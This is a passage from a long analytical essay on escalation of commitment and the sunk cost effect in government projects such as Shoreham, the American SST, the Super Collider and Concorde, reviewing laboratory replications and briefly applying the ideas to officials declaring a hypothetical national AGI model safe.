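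Most of the cost fell on people who had no say in these decisions. In December 1985, state regulators attributed $1.4 billion of it to management errors and made the shareholders absorb that amount. Customers were to pay the other $4.2 billion through their electricity bills over 40 years. In 1994 the average household paid an extra $424 for a plant that had already closed.

Ross and Staw (1993), in *Organizational Escalation and Exit*, used Shoreham to study how such an episode ends. In 1988 a state authority made three offers to buy the company's shares, and the board rejected them all. Under a settlement that took effect in 1989, the company agreed never to operate the plant and to hand it to the state, for one dollar according to Lochbaum (2012), in *Fission Stories #74*. In return, the state allowed a temporary rate increase of 5.4% and arranged to restore the company's finances.

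The settlement recovered none of the $5.6 billion, but it changed what stopping would cost the company. The company then stopped, as the principal-agent account would predict. Self-justification explains this less well, since better finances do not make it easier to admit a mistake. However, the 1986 Chernobyl accident had hardened local opposition, and the company's managers may also have concluded that they could never run the plant profitably.

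Federal regulators granted Shoreham a full operating licence in April 1989, six weeks after the company agreed to give up the plant. By then the licence had little commercial value except as a fallback in case shareholders rejected the deal in June. The U.S. Senate Subcommittee on Nuclear Regulation held a hearing on allegations that outsiders had improperly influenced the licensing process, but the allegations alone are not evidence that anyone distorted the safety judgement.

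### How to tell this view from the psychological one

The fact that leaders continued Expo 86 and Shoreham fits both views about equally well. Camerer and Weber (1998), in *The Econometrics and Behavioral Economics of Escalation of Commitment*, emphasise explanations of escalation that are compatible with rational behaviour by firms and the people in them. Separating the two views requires evidence about what officials believed and how they responded when their incentives changed.

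Private records are the most direct evidence of whether officials are protecting their careers or justifying their decisions to themselves. Officials protecting their careers should be more pessimistic in their diaries and internal estimates than in their speeches, whereas the two should match if they are justifying their decisions to themselves. If a minister told colleagues that a project was hopeless and defended it in parliament the same week, that is good evidence for the career view. The lack of such a record is weaker evidence against that view, because a careful official would not write such doubts down.

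Another test is to change the incentives. If officials stop escalating once outsiders can see the same information, or once cancellation no longer threatens their jobs, they were probably weighing the personal consequences. Escalation driven by self-justification should continue after either change, because officials would still have to admit the error to themselves. The experiments by Berg and colleagues favour the career view on this test. The other experiments count against it, at least for ordinary people playing for small sums, because having an audience did not increase escalation.

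A change of leader helps distinguish the career view from self-justification only if the new leader also continues the project. Both views imply that a successor should find it easier to stop, since the successor can blame the predecessor. If a successor who had no part in the original choice continues anyway, self-justification is an unlikely reason, while jobs, contracts and allies that depend on the project would put pressure on any leader. A treaty can have the same effect, as it did for the governments that inherited Concorde.

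### What this view predicts for a national AGI project

On the career view, the leaders of a hypothetical national AGI project might call its flagship model safe while privately doubting it. The conditions in the principal-agent account would be unusually strong. Secrecy would keep test results from the legislature and the public, few outsiders could interpret them anyway, and a president or minister who had promised the model to the country would suffer serious political damage by withholding it. According to Ross and Staw's theory, the pressure would also come from more places as the project aged. By the time the leaders had to rule on the model's safety, chip suppliers, the armed forces and regions with large data centres might all depend on a favourable decision.

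A disaster would also ruin the people who had approved the model, which gives them a personal reason for caution that Bennett never had. Whether that reason is enough depends on how their losses compare with the public's. Suppose the public gains 100 if the released model is safe and loses 9,900 if it causes a disaster. The public should then accept a chance of disaster of up to 1%. If the official loses 10 by withholding the model, gains 5 if the release goes well and loses 200 after a disaster, the official would approve the release at any risk below about 7.3%. The numbers are invented, but the gap would remain for any official whose personal losses are limited when the public's are not.

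The two psychological explanations attribute the problem to how leaders interpret the tests or how they feel about a sure loss. Under the career view, people inside the project might already have an accurate warning but would have reasons not to pass it on. Leaders would then become more cautious if outsiders could see the results, or if leaders could withhold the model without losing their jobs.

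## The view that persistence is often reasonable and that states do stop

Both views so far are about why projects continue when they should stop. Some economists and psychologists doubt the assumption that these projects should stop. If finishing a late and expensive project is the better choice, there is no bias to explain. Sceptics add that people in experiments often stop too early, and that governments do cancel projects after spending billions on them.

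### Why continuing can be the right choice

Gregory Northcraft and Gerrit Wolf argued in 1984 that the costs of a large project tend to come early and the returns late. As work advances, the remaining cost falls while the value of the finished result stays the same, so bad news that would justify cancelling a project in its first year may not justify it in the eighth.

Suppose a government starts a tunnel that will cost 1,000. It will be worth 600 when it opens and nothing before then.

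| Spent so far | Still to spend | Net gain from finishing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1,000 | −400 |
| 200 | 800 | −200 |
| 400 | 600 | 0 |
| 600 | 400 | +200 |
| 900 | 100 | +500 |

Starting a tunnel that will cost 1,000 and be worth 600 is a mistake. A minister who discovers this after spending 200 should stop, because finishing would cost another 800. Once 600 has been spent, the minister should finish, because the remaining 400 buys something worth 600. The country ends up 400 worse off than if the tunnel had never been started, but stopping would leave it 600 worse off. Ministers who considered only future costs and benefits would therefore persist more often the more they had spent, and an outsider could easily mistake this for the sunk cost effect.

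This all depends on the remaining cost falling as money is spent. If the engineers add 100 to their estimate for every 100 they spend, the remaining cost does not change and the project stays in the top row.

Continuing can also be worthwhile for what it reveals. In the earlier example of a minister's failing reactor, continuing cost the public 100 for a 20% chance of 300, an expected loss of 40. But that assumes the public must commit the whole 100 at once. If the first 10 pays for a test that shows whether the design works, the public can stop after a failure and spend the other 90 only after a success:

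0.2 × (300 − 90) − 10 = 32.

The government should then pay for the test but not yet promise to finish the reactor. With these odds, a conclusive test is worth buying if it uses less than half of the 100.

In *Do Sunk Costs Matter?*, McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010) argue that it is often rational to respond to sunk costs themselves, because of the information they carry, concern for reputation, and limits on money and time. A government that abandons a joint project may struggle to find partners for the next one, and one that has spent most of its budget may no longer be able to afford a better alternative. These consequences still lie ahead, so officials can count them even under the rule that only future costs and benefits should matter.

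The argument about information applies especially to people who take over a project. According to *Mnemonomics* (2011), past spending can be a useful clue for someone who no longer remembers why a project began, since a high price suggests that somebody once expected a high return. In an experiment testing this idea, participants were less eager to continue after high sunk costs when they had full information, and more eager when the experimenters limited what they could remember. A new minister is often in a similar position, but past spending is of little use as a clue if the predecessor started the project to win votes.

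### Sunk cost and nearness to completion

The president in Arkes and Blumer's radar-plane question had spent most of the budget and completed 90% of the work, and either fact could have made students want to finish. Donald Conlon and Howard Garland separated the two in 1993 by independently varying the money spent and the share of work completed. A project could then have used most of its budget with little work done, or be nearly finished after little spending.

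*Wearing out your shoes to prevent someone else from stepping into them* (Hoelzl and Loewenstein, 2005) reviews this study and two later ones of the same kind. All three found that people were more willing to continue when a project was closer to completion (the completion effect), and found no effect of sunk costs. This seriously undermines the use of the radar plane as proof that people chase lost money. It does not affect the ski-trip question, because neither trip was closer to completion than the other.

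The completion effect isn't always rational, either. It often makes sense because, as in the tunnel example, less remains to be paid. But people may also like finishing things, and will then spend the last 100 on a tunnel worth 50. The outclassed radar plane, for example, might have been worth less than the $1 million it still needed.

### Stopping too soon

Chip Heath argued in 1995 that people often give up on investments that are still worth making. In his account, they set a mental budget for a project and resist going over it, even when the next dollar would bring in more than a dollar. They escalate mainly when they have set no budget or can't easily track their spending.

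Heath also reinterpreted an experiment that psychologists had taken as evidence of escalation. In 1979, Brockner, Shaw and Rubin gave players $4 and started a counter that could run from 1 to 500. Each tick cost a cent, and a player won $2 if the counter reached a randomly chosen number. Players could quit every 20 ticks. The experimenters thought the players who stayed were trapped, but the chance of winning on the next tick rises as fewer numbers remain. Heath concluded that anyone with a good reason to start had a better reason to continue, so it was a mistake to quit.

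He was only partly right, at least if players cared only about the money. If every number was equally likely, a player who planned to stay until the $4 ran out would lose about 80 cents on average. Counting only from that point on, the same plan would break even after 200 ticks and gain about 25 cents after 300. It was therefore a mistake to start or to stay in during the first 200 ticks, but after that it was a mistake to quit.

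Brian Zikmund-Fisher found in 2004 that most participants quit another step-by-step task too early. Hoelzl and Loewenstein expected people to do the same in their own game, where each draw for a red marble worth $7 cost 10 cents. Players who started with $5 could expect to end up with $5.91 if they kept drawing. In 84 pairs of players, people stayed longer when someone else could take over their game, or when they would learn what they had missed by quitting. The thought of someone else winning pushed people towards the better choice in this game, but a government that fears a rival will profit from its abandoned work could feel the same pressure to continue a bad project.

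*Sunk cost in investment decisions* (Negrini, Riedl and Wibral, 2022) is the most direct challenge to the sunk cost effect. In its two-stage investment task, people who had invested more at the start were less likely to continue. The same study found the usual sunk cost effect when it asked about hypothetical scenarios, the method that Staw used and that Arkes and Blumer mostly used. Arkes and Blumer's test with real money, the theatre experiment, gave only weak evidence of the effect.

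Escalation may also wear off. Staw gave his students only one decision after the bad news, so he could not see what they would do next. In 1986, Bruce McCain had participants make a longer series of decisions and found that they invested more after the first failure but cut back as failures continued. State projects usually need new money every year, which gives governments repeated chances to cut back too. But McCain's participants received clear results within minutes, while a reactor or an aircraft can take a decade to fail.

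### The American supersonic airliner

In June 1963, President Kennedy committed the United States to building a supersonic transport (SST), an airliner that would be larger and faster than Concorde. He told Congress that the government would pay no more than $750 million, according to Invention & Technology's *Going Nowhere Fast*. According to *The Supersonic Transport*, a case history from the 1970s, he also said that unsolvable technical problems, poor economics, or sonic booms that the public would not accept could justify changing or ending the project.

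Boeing won the contract with a design whose wings swung back in flight, then found the machinery was too heavy. The planned weight rose from Kennedy's 350,000 pounds to 750,000, and the expected boom grew with it. When President Nixon took office in 1969, he ordered two reviews. In one, officials found the economics doubtful and said a very high percentage of people would find the booms intolerable. In the other, outside experts led by the physicist Richard Garwin recommended withdrawing government support. *The Supersonic Transport* points out that all three of Kennedy's grounds for stopping had been met by then. Nixon continued anyway, saying he wanted the country to keep leading the world in air transport.

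His science adviser, Lee DuBridge, left a private record that helps to identify career motives. In March 1969, he wrote that the government should not subsidise a device with "neither commercial attractiveness nor public acceptance". A year later, he said he shared the President's faith that industry would solve the problems, and told a congressman, "I am a soldier." He may have changed his mind, but loyalty to his employer is a simpler explanation.

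Congress stopped the project. Lawmakers had approved its funding by wide margins in 1969, even though the officials' unfavourable review had become public, but they turned against the project within about a year.

| Date | Chamber | Vote | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 1970 | House | 176–172 | Approved funding |
| December 1970 | Senate | 52–41 | Rejected funding |
| 18 March 1971 | House | 215–204 | Rejected funding |
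| 24 March 1971 | Senate | 51–46 | Rejected funding |
| May 1971 | Senate | 58–37 | Rejected an attempt to revive the project |

By the March votes, the government had spent $864 million. NZPA-Reuter reported that it wanted another $134 million to reach the end of the financial year, and then $350 million to finish and test two prototypes by the end of 1973. With $484 million still to come, the government had already spent almost two-thirds of the money for the prototypes. Supporters could argue that it made sense to finish them, but somebody would still have had to pay to turn them into an aircraft that airlines would buy at nearly $40 million each.

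Opponents of the supersonic transport (SST) attacked its noise, its possible damage to the upper atmosphere, and the use of public money to benefit a few wealthy travellers. Environmental groups made the plane an issue in the 1970 elections, and candidates challenged senators who had voted for it. In Time's *How the SST Died*, Senator Clinton Anderson, a former supporter, says he switched because his mail had run heavily against the plane. Nixon lobbied hard, but 17 Republican senators voted against him.

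Time notes that the 11 new senators opposed the plane by the same margin as the 11 they had replaced, so newcomers did not decide the Senate vote. Many other senators reversed their own earlier votes, which fits poorly with the idea that people cling to a choice because they made it. The reversals fit the career view better, since voters had made continuing riskier for senators' careers than stopping.

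In May, the House approved $85.3 million to restart work, and Nixon warned senators that ending the project would cost more than finishing the prototypes. But Boeing's chairman, William Allen, estimated that a restart would take $500 million to $1 billion more, and several wavering senators dropped their support. Those senators, at least, seem to have been thinking about future costs. Najeeb Halaby, who had promoted the plane as head of the Federal Aviation Agency under Kennedy, later said that it "would have been a financial disaster for all concerned".

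### The Superconducting Super Collider

The Super Collider was a machine for smashing protons together in a 54-mile circular tunnel in Texas. AIP's *Looking Back* (1993) traces its cost from an early figure of just over $4 billion. In 1989, a senior Energy Department official said the government would build it for $5.9 billion or not at all. By 1991 the department's estimate was $8.25 billion, and construction continued.

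In *Federal Research* (1992), Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office, predicted that funding for the Superconducting Super Collider would become more likely to continue as investment grew and construction advanced, even if costs rose and other countries refused to help. At the time, Congress had provided about $1.3 billion. Eighteen months later, with about $2 billion spent, it cancelled the project.

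The collider was then about one-fifth complete, with 11 miles of tunnel built, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Terminating the Super Collider*. About $2 billion had been spent, and GAO's *Federal Research* (1993) had put the total cost at more than $11 billion, leaving about $9 billion to spend. That was more than the department's 1991 estimate for the entire machine, although that estimate had left out $1.2 billion that other sources were to provide. The project was still close to the top row of the tunnel table.

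On 30 September 1993, the Senate voted 57–42 to set aside an amendment that would have ended the Superconducting Super Collider. The House voted 282–143 to end it on 19 October, and two days later negotiators from both chambers agreed to do so. The Los Angeles Times article *Congress Pulls the Plug on Super Collider* (1993) reports that they redirected the $640 million the Clinton administration had requested for construction to shutting the project down.

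Few of the collider's opponents attacked the science. Sherwood Boehlert, who helped lead the House campaign against the project, called it good science that the country could not afford. Members wanted to cut the budget deficit, foreign governments had contributed little, and the project lacked a proper system for tracking its spending. AIP also reports that 81 of the 113 first-term members who took part in the key House vote opposed the collider. If that was the October vote, the other members also opposed it, by 201 to 111, so the House would have ended the project even without the first-term members.

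Since shutting down would cost at least $640 million, finishing was worthwhile only if the collider's results were worth more than about $8.4 billion, and that threshold was somewhat higher if the money had a better use. Discoveries about the origin of matter are hard to price, so we can't tell from this arithmetic whether Congress was right. Congress also did not judge every project by the same standard. It kept funding the space station, which AIP says had many of the same problems but supported more jobs, spread more widely across the country.

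In both cases, the executive branch wanted to continue and Congress overruled it. The cancellations show that a state can stop a project when someone outside the project controls the money, but they are weaker evidence that the people running a project will stop it themselves. The Defense Department did end one of its own projects, the Navy's A-12 aircraft, after spending about $3 billion, according to GAO's *Information on the A-12 Default Termination* (1991). But the contractors had failed to deliver on schedule, so the department could blame them and had less need to admit an error of its own.

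### How famous failures distort the evidence

Shoreham is well known because it failed expensively. If the company had cancelled it in 1973, when the estimate was a tenth of the final cost, few people outside Long Island would remember it. Researchers looking for cases of escalation find projects that continued and failed, because those cause scandals and inquiries.

In a hypothetical group of 100 state projects that receive equally bad news, governments cancel 50, finish 40 that turn out to be worth the remaining cost, and finish 10 that become disasters. Someone who studies only the 10 disasters will find that officials ignored the warnings every time. Across the whole group, governments stopped half of the time, and when they continued they were right in four cases out of five. Researchers can't estimate the real proportions from a collection of disasters. They would need a list of projects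 drawn up when the bad news arrived, before anyone knew how they would end.

Hindsight also affects which decisions look foolish. When a struggling project recovers, people praise its leaders for their perseverance, although those leaders may have had no better evidence than the leaders of a project that failed. Mistaken cancellations are harder to identify, since nobody knows what the abandoned project would have produced. The sceptics' own examples, the SST and the Super Collider, are famous because Congress cancelled them, so they show that cancellation is possible but not how common it is.

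### When good reasons become excuses

An official with a bad motive can use any of these arguments for continuing, but some are easier to check than others. An independent auditor can estimate the remaining cost and the cost of cancelling, and could have tested Nixon's claim that stopping would be more expensive than finishing the prototypes. The auditor also needs to ask what "finished" means, because a project that has nearly built a prototype may still be far from producing anything useful.

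Waiting for information is a good reason to continue a project only if some result would make the official stop. Asking officials to name that result in advance helps, but the American cases show that it achieves little when the same people decide whether to act on it. Nixon continued after all three of Kennedy's conditions for stopping had been met, and the Energy Department did not abandon the collider when its cost estimate passed $5.9 billion.

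Reputation is the hardest reason for continuing a project to check. A country may lose partners or influence if it abandons a commitment, but officials can claim this about almost any project, and they may be protecting their own reputations. Nixon's wish to lead the world in air transport, for example, could have justified an SST no matter how much it cost.

None of these reasons for persisting supports declaring a system safe. If another three months of tests could reveal a dangerous flaw in a national AGI project's flagship model, the value of that information would give the government a reason both to keep paying for the project and to delay declaring the model safe, especially if the project had no close rival.

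## How far repeated experiments support Staw

The evidence that past investment biases decision-makers comes mainly from laboratory experiments, and Staw's is now fifty years old. Researchers have since repeated both his experiment and tests of the wider sunk cost effect, often with larger samples. The sunk cost effect usually reappears, though it tends to be smaller than in the original studies. Staw's evidence for self-justification was that people gave especially large sums to a division after bad news if they had chosen it themselves, but the two closest repetitions of his experiment did not find this pattern.

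### Repeating Staw's experiment

Staw's main evidence for self-justification was that having made the first choice affected later funding more after bad results than after good ones. Some early repetitions used only people who had made the first choice. Armstrong and colleagues describe one by Singer and Singer from the mid-1980s, in which 96 people whose chosen division had failed gave it an average of 46% of the new money, far below the 64.8% in Staw's experiment. Armstrong and colleagues turned Staw's case into a marketing decision, about advertising or product design, and gave it to 365 people, most of them business undergraduates in New Zealand. Some versions presented the results as covering five years, as in Staw's case, and others presented the same figures as covering five quarters.

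| Decision | Period | People | Share given after bad results | Share given after good results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Research (Staw, 1976) | Years | 119 | 64.8% | 46.0% |
| Advertising, MBA students | Years | 79 | 57.8% | 58.8% |
| Advertising, undergraduates | Years | 26 | 55.5% | 64.8% |
| Advertising, undergraduates | Quarters | 28 | 64.3% | 53.6% |
| Advertising, New Zealand | Years | 56 | 49.8% | 50.4% |
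| Advertising, New Zealand | Quarters | 49 | 58.1% | 54.2% |
| Product design, New Zealand | Years | 59 | 45.8% | 48.5% |
| Product design, New Zealand | Quarters | 68 | 47.5% | 56.3% |

Only two of the seven new comparisons differed in the direction Staw found, and neither difference was statistically significant. Both used quarterly advertising figures, so those participants may have thought 15 months was too soon to judge. But the quarterly version about product design had the opposite result. These experiments show that people don't reliably put more into their own division when it fails than when it succeeds. They can't show whether responsibility matters, because every participant had made the first choice.

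Białek and colleagues brought back the comparison with people who had inherited the choice. They gave Staw's case, translated into Polish, to 425 people and analysed 365 of them, leaving out anyone who had rushed through the survey or taken far too long. Participants gave more money to whichever division was doing well. Whether they had made the first choice themselves made no detectable difference, either overall or after bad results. Only 40 people split the money evenly, which would be the natural answer for someone who didn't care.

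One change by Białek and colleagues may have made Staw's result harder to reproduce. They dropped the written explanation of the first choice because they thought it mixed the effect of responsibility with that of thinking harder about the decision. This tests responsibility more cleanly, but arguing for a choice may be part of what commits people to it.

The other close repetition is *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*, by Nandita Dhanda and colleagues, who preregistered it by publicly recording their plans in advance. Their 400 participants, Americans recruited online with an average age of 39, read the same case as Staw's students. The table shows how much of the $20 million, in millions, the participants gave to the division that had received the first investment.

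| Results of the first investment | Made the first choice | Inherited it | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good | 11.49 | 9.02 | 2.47 |
| Bad | 8.41 | 6.99 | 1.42 |

As in Staw's experiment, people gave more to a division they had chosen themselves, on average about $2 million more, or about 0.4 standard deviations. But they gave less after bad results, whereas Staw's students had given more. Having chosen the division also increased the amount people gave by somewhat more after good results than after bad ones. This is the opposite of what self-justification predicts, though chance could easily explain it.

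Strictly speaking, the responsibility effect is only the $1.42 million difference in the bottom row, which is roughly twice its standard error. It would pass an ordinary significance test on its own, but not the stricter test that Dhanda and colleagues used for comparing several pairs of groups.

Neither of these two replications found Staw's pattern, and small samples don't easily explain why. If responsibility mattered more after failure, and by as much as in Staw's data, each study had a better than 80% chance of detecting it. A pattern half as strong could still exist, because both studies would probably have missed it.

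Dhanda and colleagues also repeated a 2007 experiment on responsibility by Wong and Kwong, asking 568 Americans to imagine waiting at a bus stop with a $10 bet that the bus would come soon. Some imagined they had made the bet themselves, and others that they had taken it over from a friend. There was no detectable difference in how willing the two groups were to continue the bet, although Wong and Kwong had found a large one. Among people who knew they would learn the outcome whether or not they continued, those who had made the bet expected more regret both if they withdrew and the bus came and if they continued and it didn't. Feeling responsible may make people care more about being right without pushing them towards continuing.

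Economists have produced a result more favorable to Staw. Martens and Orzen (2021), in *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, rebuilt his experiment under the rules of experimental economics, where participants' earnings normally depend on their decisions. They varied who had made the first investment, whether the news about it was good or bad, and whether that news came with an actual gain or loss. People reacted differently to bad news when it came with a financial loss and when they had made the investment themselves. Responsibility may therefore matter more when people have lost something. That would support the theory but wouldn't explain Staw's own result, because his students lost nothing.

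### What Staw's participants could not know

As Armstrong and colleagues objected, Staw's case didn't show what another dollar would earn in either division, yet he assured his students that they had enough information. Armstrong and colleagues gave the same assurance in their first experiment, then dropped it because they saw no reason to mislead people. In their last experiment, 78 of 127 participants said they would have liked to know more. That complaint was fair, although the questionnaire invited it by asking what else would have helped.

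Given this objection, even a perfect replication would not show that people overspend on a failing investment they were responsible for, which is one common reading of the experiment. Nobody can say that 64.8% was too much for the failing division without knowing how much it should have received.

Incomplete figures are less of a problem for the comparison between people who made the choice and people who inherited it, since both groups had the same figures. But they also let people rely on their own opinions, which strengthens the objection by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues that people who choose a division probably prefer it anyway.

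Suppose each participant privately favours one of the two divisions and gives it $12 million of the $20 million, regardless of how it has performed or who chose it first. Participants who make the first choice pick their favourite and later give it $12 million. Of those who inherit a random choice, half get their favourite and give it $12 million, and half get the other division and give it $8 million, for an average of $10 million. Researchers would find that people gave $2 million more to divisions they had chosen themselves, even though nobody was trying to justify an earlier decision.

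In this example the $2 million difference is the same after good and bad results. Dhanda and colleagues found a similar pattern, with an average difference of $1.9 million and no reliable sign that it depended on the results. Private preferences could therefore explain the part of Staw's finding that held up. They would less easily explain a larger difference after failure, so that pattern was Staw's best evidence, but it did not reappear. A better test would tell participants what each division is likely to earn from new money, so that their private opinions had less influence.

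### The wider sunk cost effect and publication bias

Far more studies have examined sunk costs than have repeated Staw's experiment. In a 2012 meta-analysis, Sleesman and colleagues pooled the results of earlier escalation research to estimate the strength of effects. According to Jackson (2018), the meta-analysis covered more than 160 studies and found strong evidence that past spending is associated with escalation. However, pooling doesn't correct flaws that the studies share. If a project that has used most of its budget is also nearly finished, as in the radar-plane question, adding more studies of this kind won't separate the effect of past spending from the effect of being close to completion.

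Publication bias can also distort a meta-analysis. It arises when journals print positive results more readily than negative ones, or when researchers don't submit the negative ones. Suppose the true effect is 0.2 standard deviations and many laboratories each compare two groups of 30 people. A difference then has to reach about 0.5 standard deviations to be statistically significant, and only about one laboratory in eight will find one that large. If only those laboratories publish, every published estimate will be at least two and a half times too large, and averaging the estimates will make the result more precise without correcting the bias.

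Preregistration stops researchers from changing their hypotheses to fit the data, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will publish the results. The history of Staw's experiment gives some reason to worry about this. Dhanda and colleagues counted about 3,000 citations of it, but knew of only one published replication close to the original, the Polish one. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an online catalogue of replications, lists one failed and one mixed attempt, the earlier from 2021. Dhanda and colleagues collected data on Staw's case in November 2018, but the results did not appear in print until June 2025.

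A registered report also deals with that problem, because reviewers judge the plan before the researchers collect any data and accept the paper in principle whatever the result. Petrov, Chan and colleagues (2023) used this format in *Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money* to repeat experiments that Dilip Soman had published in 2001. Of these studies, theirs is the best protected against publication bias, but the format protects only this one result and can't correct the older literature.

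In one of Soman's scenarios, a student entering a design competition has already put a lot of money or time into a rocket engine, then learns that last year's winner also worked on a rocket engine. Finishing the engine would take the same further resources as designing a solar-powered pump instead. Other participants read a version in which the student has invested nothing in either design. The table shows how many chose the rocket engine.

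| What the student had invested | Study | With the investment | Without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Money | Soman (2001) | 55.1% | 24.0% |
| Money | Petrov and colleagues | 31.0% | 10.9% |
| Time | Soman (2001) | 20.4% | 19.0% |
| Time | Petrov and colleagues | 34.5% | 7.1% |

This is better evidence than the radar-plane question because the two designs cost the same to finish, so a lower remaining cost cannot explain why participants chose the one they had invested in. They could still have supposed that a design with more work behind it would turn out better. Past spending raised the share who chose the rocket engine by about 20 percentage points, compared with 31 points in Soman's study. Most people who had already invested in the engine still switched to the pump.

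Soman thought that people find it harder to keep track of past time than past money, and in his data time had no effect in this scenario. Petrov and colleagues found an effect at least as large for time as for money. Their results were closer to Soman's in a second scenario, where participants held tickets to a play and to a concert they would enjoy more. When participants had spent more money on the play, 48.2% chose it, compared with 13.3% when they had spent more time on it. That scenario had no group without a sunk cost, and some people may have taken a more expensive ticket as a sign of a better evening, as some may have with the ski trips.

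The main weakness of this replication is how many people it left out. Petrov and colleagues analysed 821 of the 1,348 people who started the survey. They excluded the others mostly for failing a question about what they had just read. People failed more often in some versions of the story than in others, which can make the remaining groups differ in ways that random assignment was meant to prevent. But the conclusions were the same when Petrov and colleagues included everyone.

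Other recent work supports the wider effect but suggests a different cause. *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste*, another registered report, describes an attempt to repeat three scenarios from a 1996 study in which Hal Arkes argued that people harm their own interests to avoid waste. The original result appeared again in two of the three scenarios, and in one of those two, participants rated avoiding waste as their most important reason.

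On the other hand, *Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects* describes two preregistered experiments with a task designed so that quitting wasted nothing. People were still more likely to persist when they or a partner had already put in effort. The partner effect is hard to explain by self-justification, because participants had no decision of their own to defend. Participants also persisted more when they thought their partner could see them. The experimenters had not predicted this, and the much larger experiment by Dorison and colleagues found no effect of being observed, so the result needs another test.

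The evidence is therefore stronger for the sunk cost effect than for the responsibility effect, but the reverse effect in Negrini and colleagues' investment task is still hard to reconcile with the sunk cost effect. Petrov and colleagues' replication can't resolve this conflict because its choices were hypothetical.

### The failed test of cognitive dissonance

Staw's explanation grew out of research on cognitive dissonance, and a standard experiment in that field, known as induced compliance, has also failed to replicate. In it, people write an essay against their own opinion. The experimenter instructs some of them to write it and asks the others in a way that leaves them feeling free to refuse. According to the theory, people who felt free can't blame the experimenter, so they ease their discomfort by moving their opinion towards the essay. Staw's experiment similarly compares people who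 chose a course themselves with people who had it chosen for them.

In 2024, David Vaidis and colleagues reported a test of induced compliance by 39 laboratories in 19 countries, with 4,898 participants. People who wrote an essay against their own view shifted toward the essay's position, compared with people who wrote about something neutral. However, those who had felt free to refuse did not end up significantly closer to that position than those who had followed instructions.

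Pauer, Linne and Erb argued in a reply that the procedure gives people an illusion of choice rather than actual control, since nearly everyone agrees to a polite request from an experimenter. If so, the failure counts against the procedure more than against the theory. But this defence applies less to Staw's experiment, because people in it really did pick one of two divisions, and the replications with that real choice still didn't find what self-justification predicts.

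Writing an essay for a researcher is also very different from launching a national project, so the 2024 result does not show that ministers never justify themselves. It does remove some outside support for Staw's finding, which psychologists could once treat as a special case of a well-established law and which now depends more on its own evidence. Another piece of that evidence has also weakened, since Schultze and Schulz-Hardt (2012) found in three experiments that people responsible for a failure did not search for information in a more biased way than others.

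The shift among people who wrote against their own view suggests a different risk, that arguing for something may change what people believe whether or not they chose to argue for it. If so, a minister who inherits a project and defends it in parliament every month could come to believe in it as firmly as the minister who started it.

### What experiments can say about ministers and agencies

Experiments can isolate the effect of past spending by randomly assigning people to scenarios that differ only in how much has already been spent, whereas a historian of a famous project has to guess what would have happened had the earlier spending been different. The rocket-engine scenario comes close to this design, and its results make it reasonable to think that past spending can sway a choice even when the remaining costs are equal.

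The 20-point difference comes from people answering a question about an imaginary competition in which they had nothing to lose, so it doesn't estimate how many failing state projects survive because of sunk costs. The sunk-cost bias could be stronger in a minister who has defended a project for years and staked an election on it, but auditors, opponents and a finance ministry looking for money could weaken it. Experiments with students can't show which effect is larger.

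Earlier mistakes may matter too. In two experiments by Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester, innovation managers who had persisted with a failing project differed from those who had dropped a promising one in how they escalated on the next product. The students in Staw's experiment came to his case with no such history. A minister who once cancelled an aircraft that a rival country then sold successfully might read the next set of bad figures differently from one who once held on too long.

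Agencies are even harder to study this way, because most of these experiments put one person in charge. In a review passage that Dorison and colleagues quote, Sleesman and colleagues complained that researchers had neglected the social and structural causes of escalation. Ross and Staw thought these causes would take over late in a project's life. A failure to replicate Staw's experiment is therefore weak evidence about Shoreham or Expo 86, where escalation may never have depended on anyone's self-image.

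None of these experiments asked anyone to judge whether something was safe, so they are even weaker evidence about safety declarations. The closest evidence is in *Harm to others reduces the sunk-cost effect* (Hamzagic, Derksen and colleagues, 2020), which found that past investment had less influence when continuing would hurt other people. This is mildly reassuring about officials who know that a system is dangerous. But participants were told about the harm, while an official with an ambiguous test result doesn't know whether there will be any.

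## Why Britain and France did not cancel Concorde

Britain and France agreed in 1962 to build Concorde, a supersonic airliner. It entered service in 1976, years late and far over budget, and only the two countries' national airlines ever bought it. Cabinet papers, legal advice and cost estimates survive from most of the occasions when British ministers considered leaving the project. They record many reasons for staying, but money already spent is rarely one of them, even though Concorde is the standard example of a state continuing a project because of its sunk costs.

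### Where the phrase came from

The phrase "Concorde fallacy" comes from biology. In 1972 Robert Trivers argued that animals should care for their young so as not to waste what they have already invested in them. Dawkins and Carlisle replied in 1976 that only expected future benefits should count, and compared Trivers's reasoning to the British government's spending on Concorde. Coleman and Gross (1991), in *Parental Investment Theory*, trace the wording "commit the Concorde fallacy" to slightly later papers by Weatherhead and by Dawkins and Brockmann. None of these biologists could have checked the example against the Cabinet's papers, which British governments then kept closed for 30 years.

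Coleman and Gross think the phrase "Concorde fallacy" is misleading even for animals. Suppose one bird lays two eggs and another lays four, and an experimenter removes two of the four. Both birds now have two eggs, but the second has used up more of her strength and can expect fewer young in future. Her current eggs are therefore worth more to her relative to later broods, and she should defend them harder. She is responding to how her past effort changed her future options, even though she appears to be honouring a sunk cost. Britain's options had also changed, though more because of a treaty than because of past spending.

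The table shows what British ministers knew when they made the main decisions. Amounts are in the prices of the time. Where the records give only a joint figure, Britain's share is half of it.

| Decision | Development estimate, both countries | Britain had spent | Britain still had to spend | Expected cost to Britain of cancelling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 1962 | £150–170 million | Little beyond research and design studies | £75–85 million | Nothing |
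| June 1964 | £275 million | £15–25 million by the end of the year | About £110–125 million | No figure given |
| October 1964 to January 1965 | No new figure | As above | As above | About £200 million in damages, by one minister's recollection |
| March 1974 | £1,070 million | £405 million | £130 million on development, or £205–245 million net to finish 16 aircraft | £80 million, plus any damages |

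### A treaty with no way out

In 1962 a Cabinet committee under R. A. Butler, the deputy prime minister, studied the Concorde proposal and could not agree on it. Most of the committee thought the expected economic return could not justify the aircraft. They expected sales of well under 170, and Britain's national airline said that on purely commercial grounds it would rather wait to see which supersonic airliner turned out best. Owen (2002), in *Concorde*, reprints the committee's report with later Cabinet papers and the recollections of ministers, officials and engineers at a 1998 seminar.

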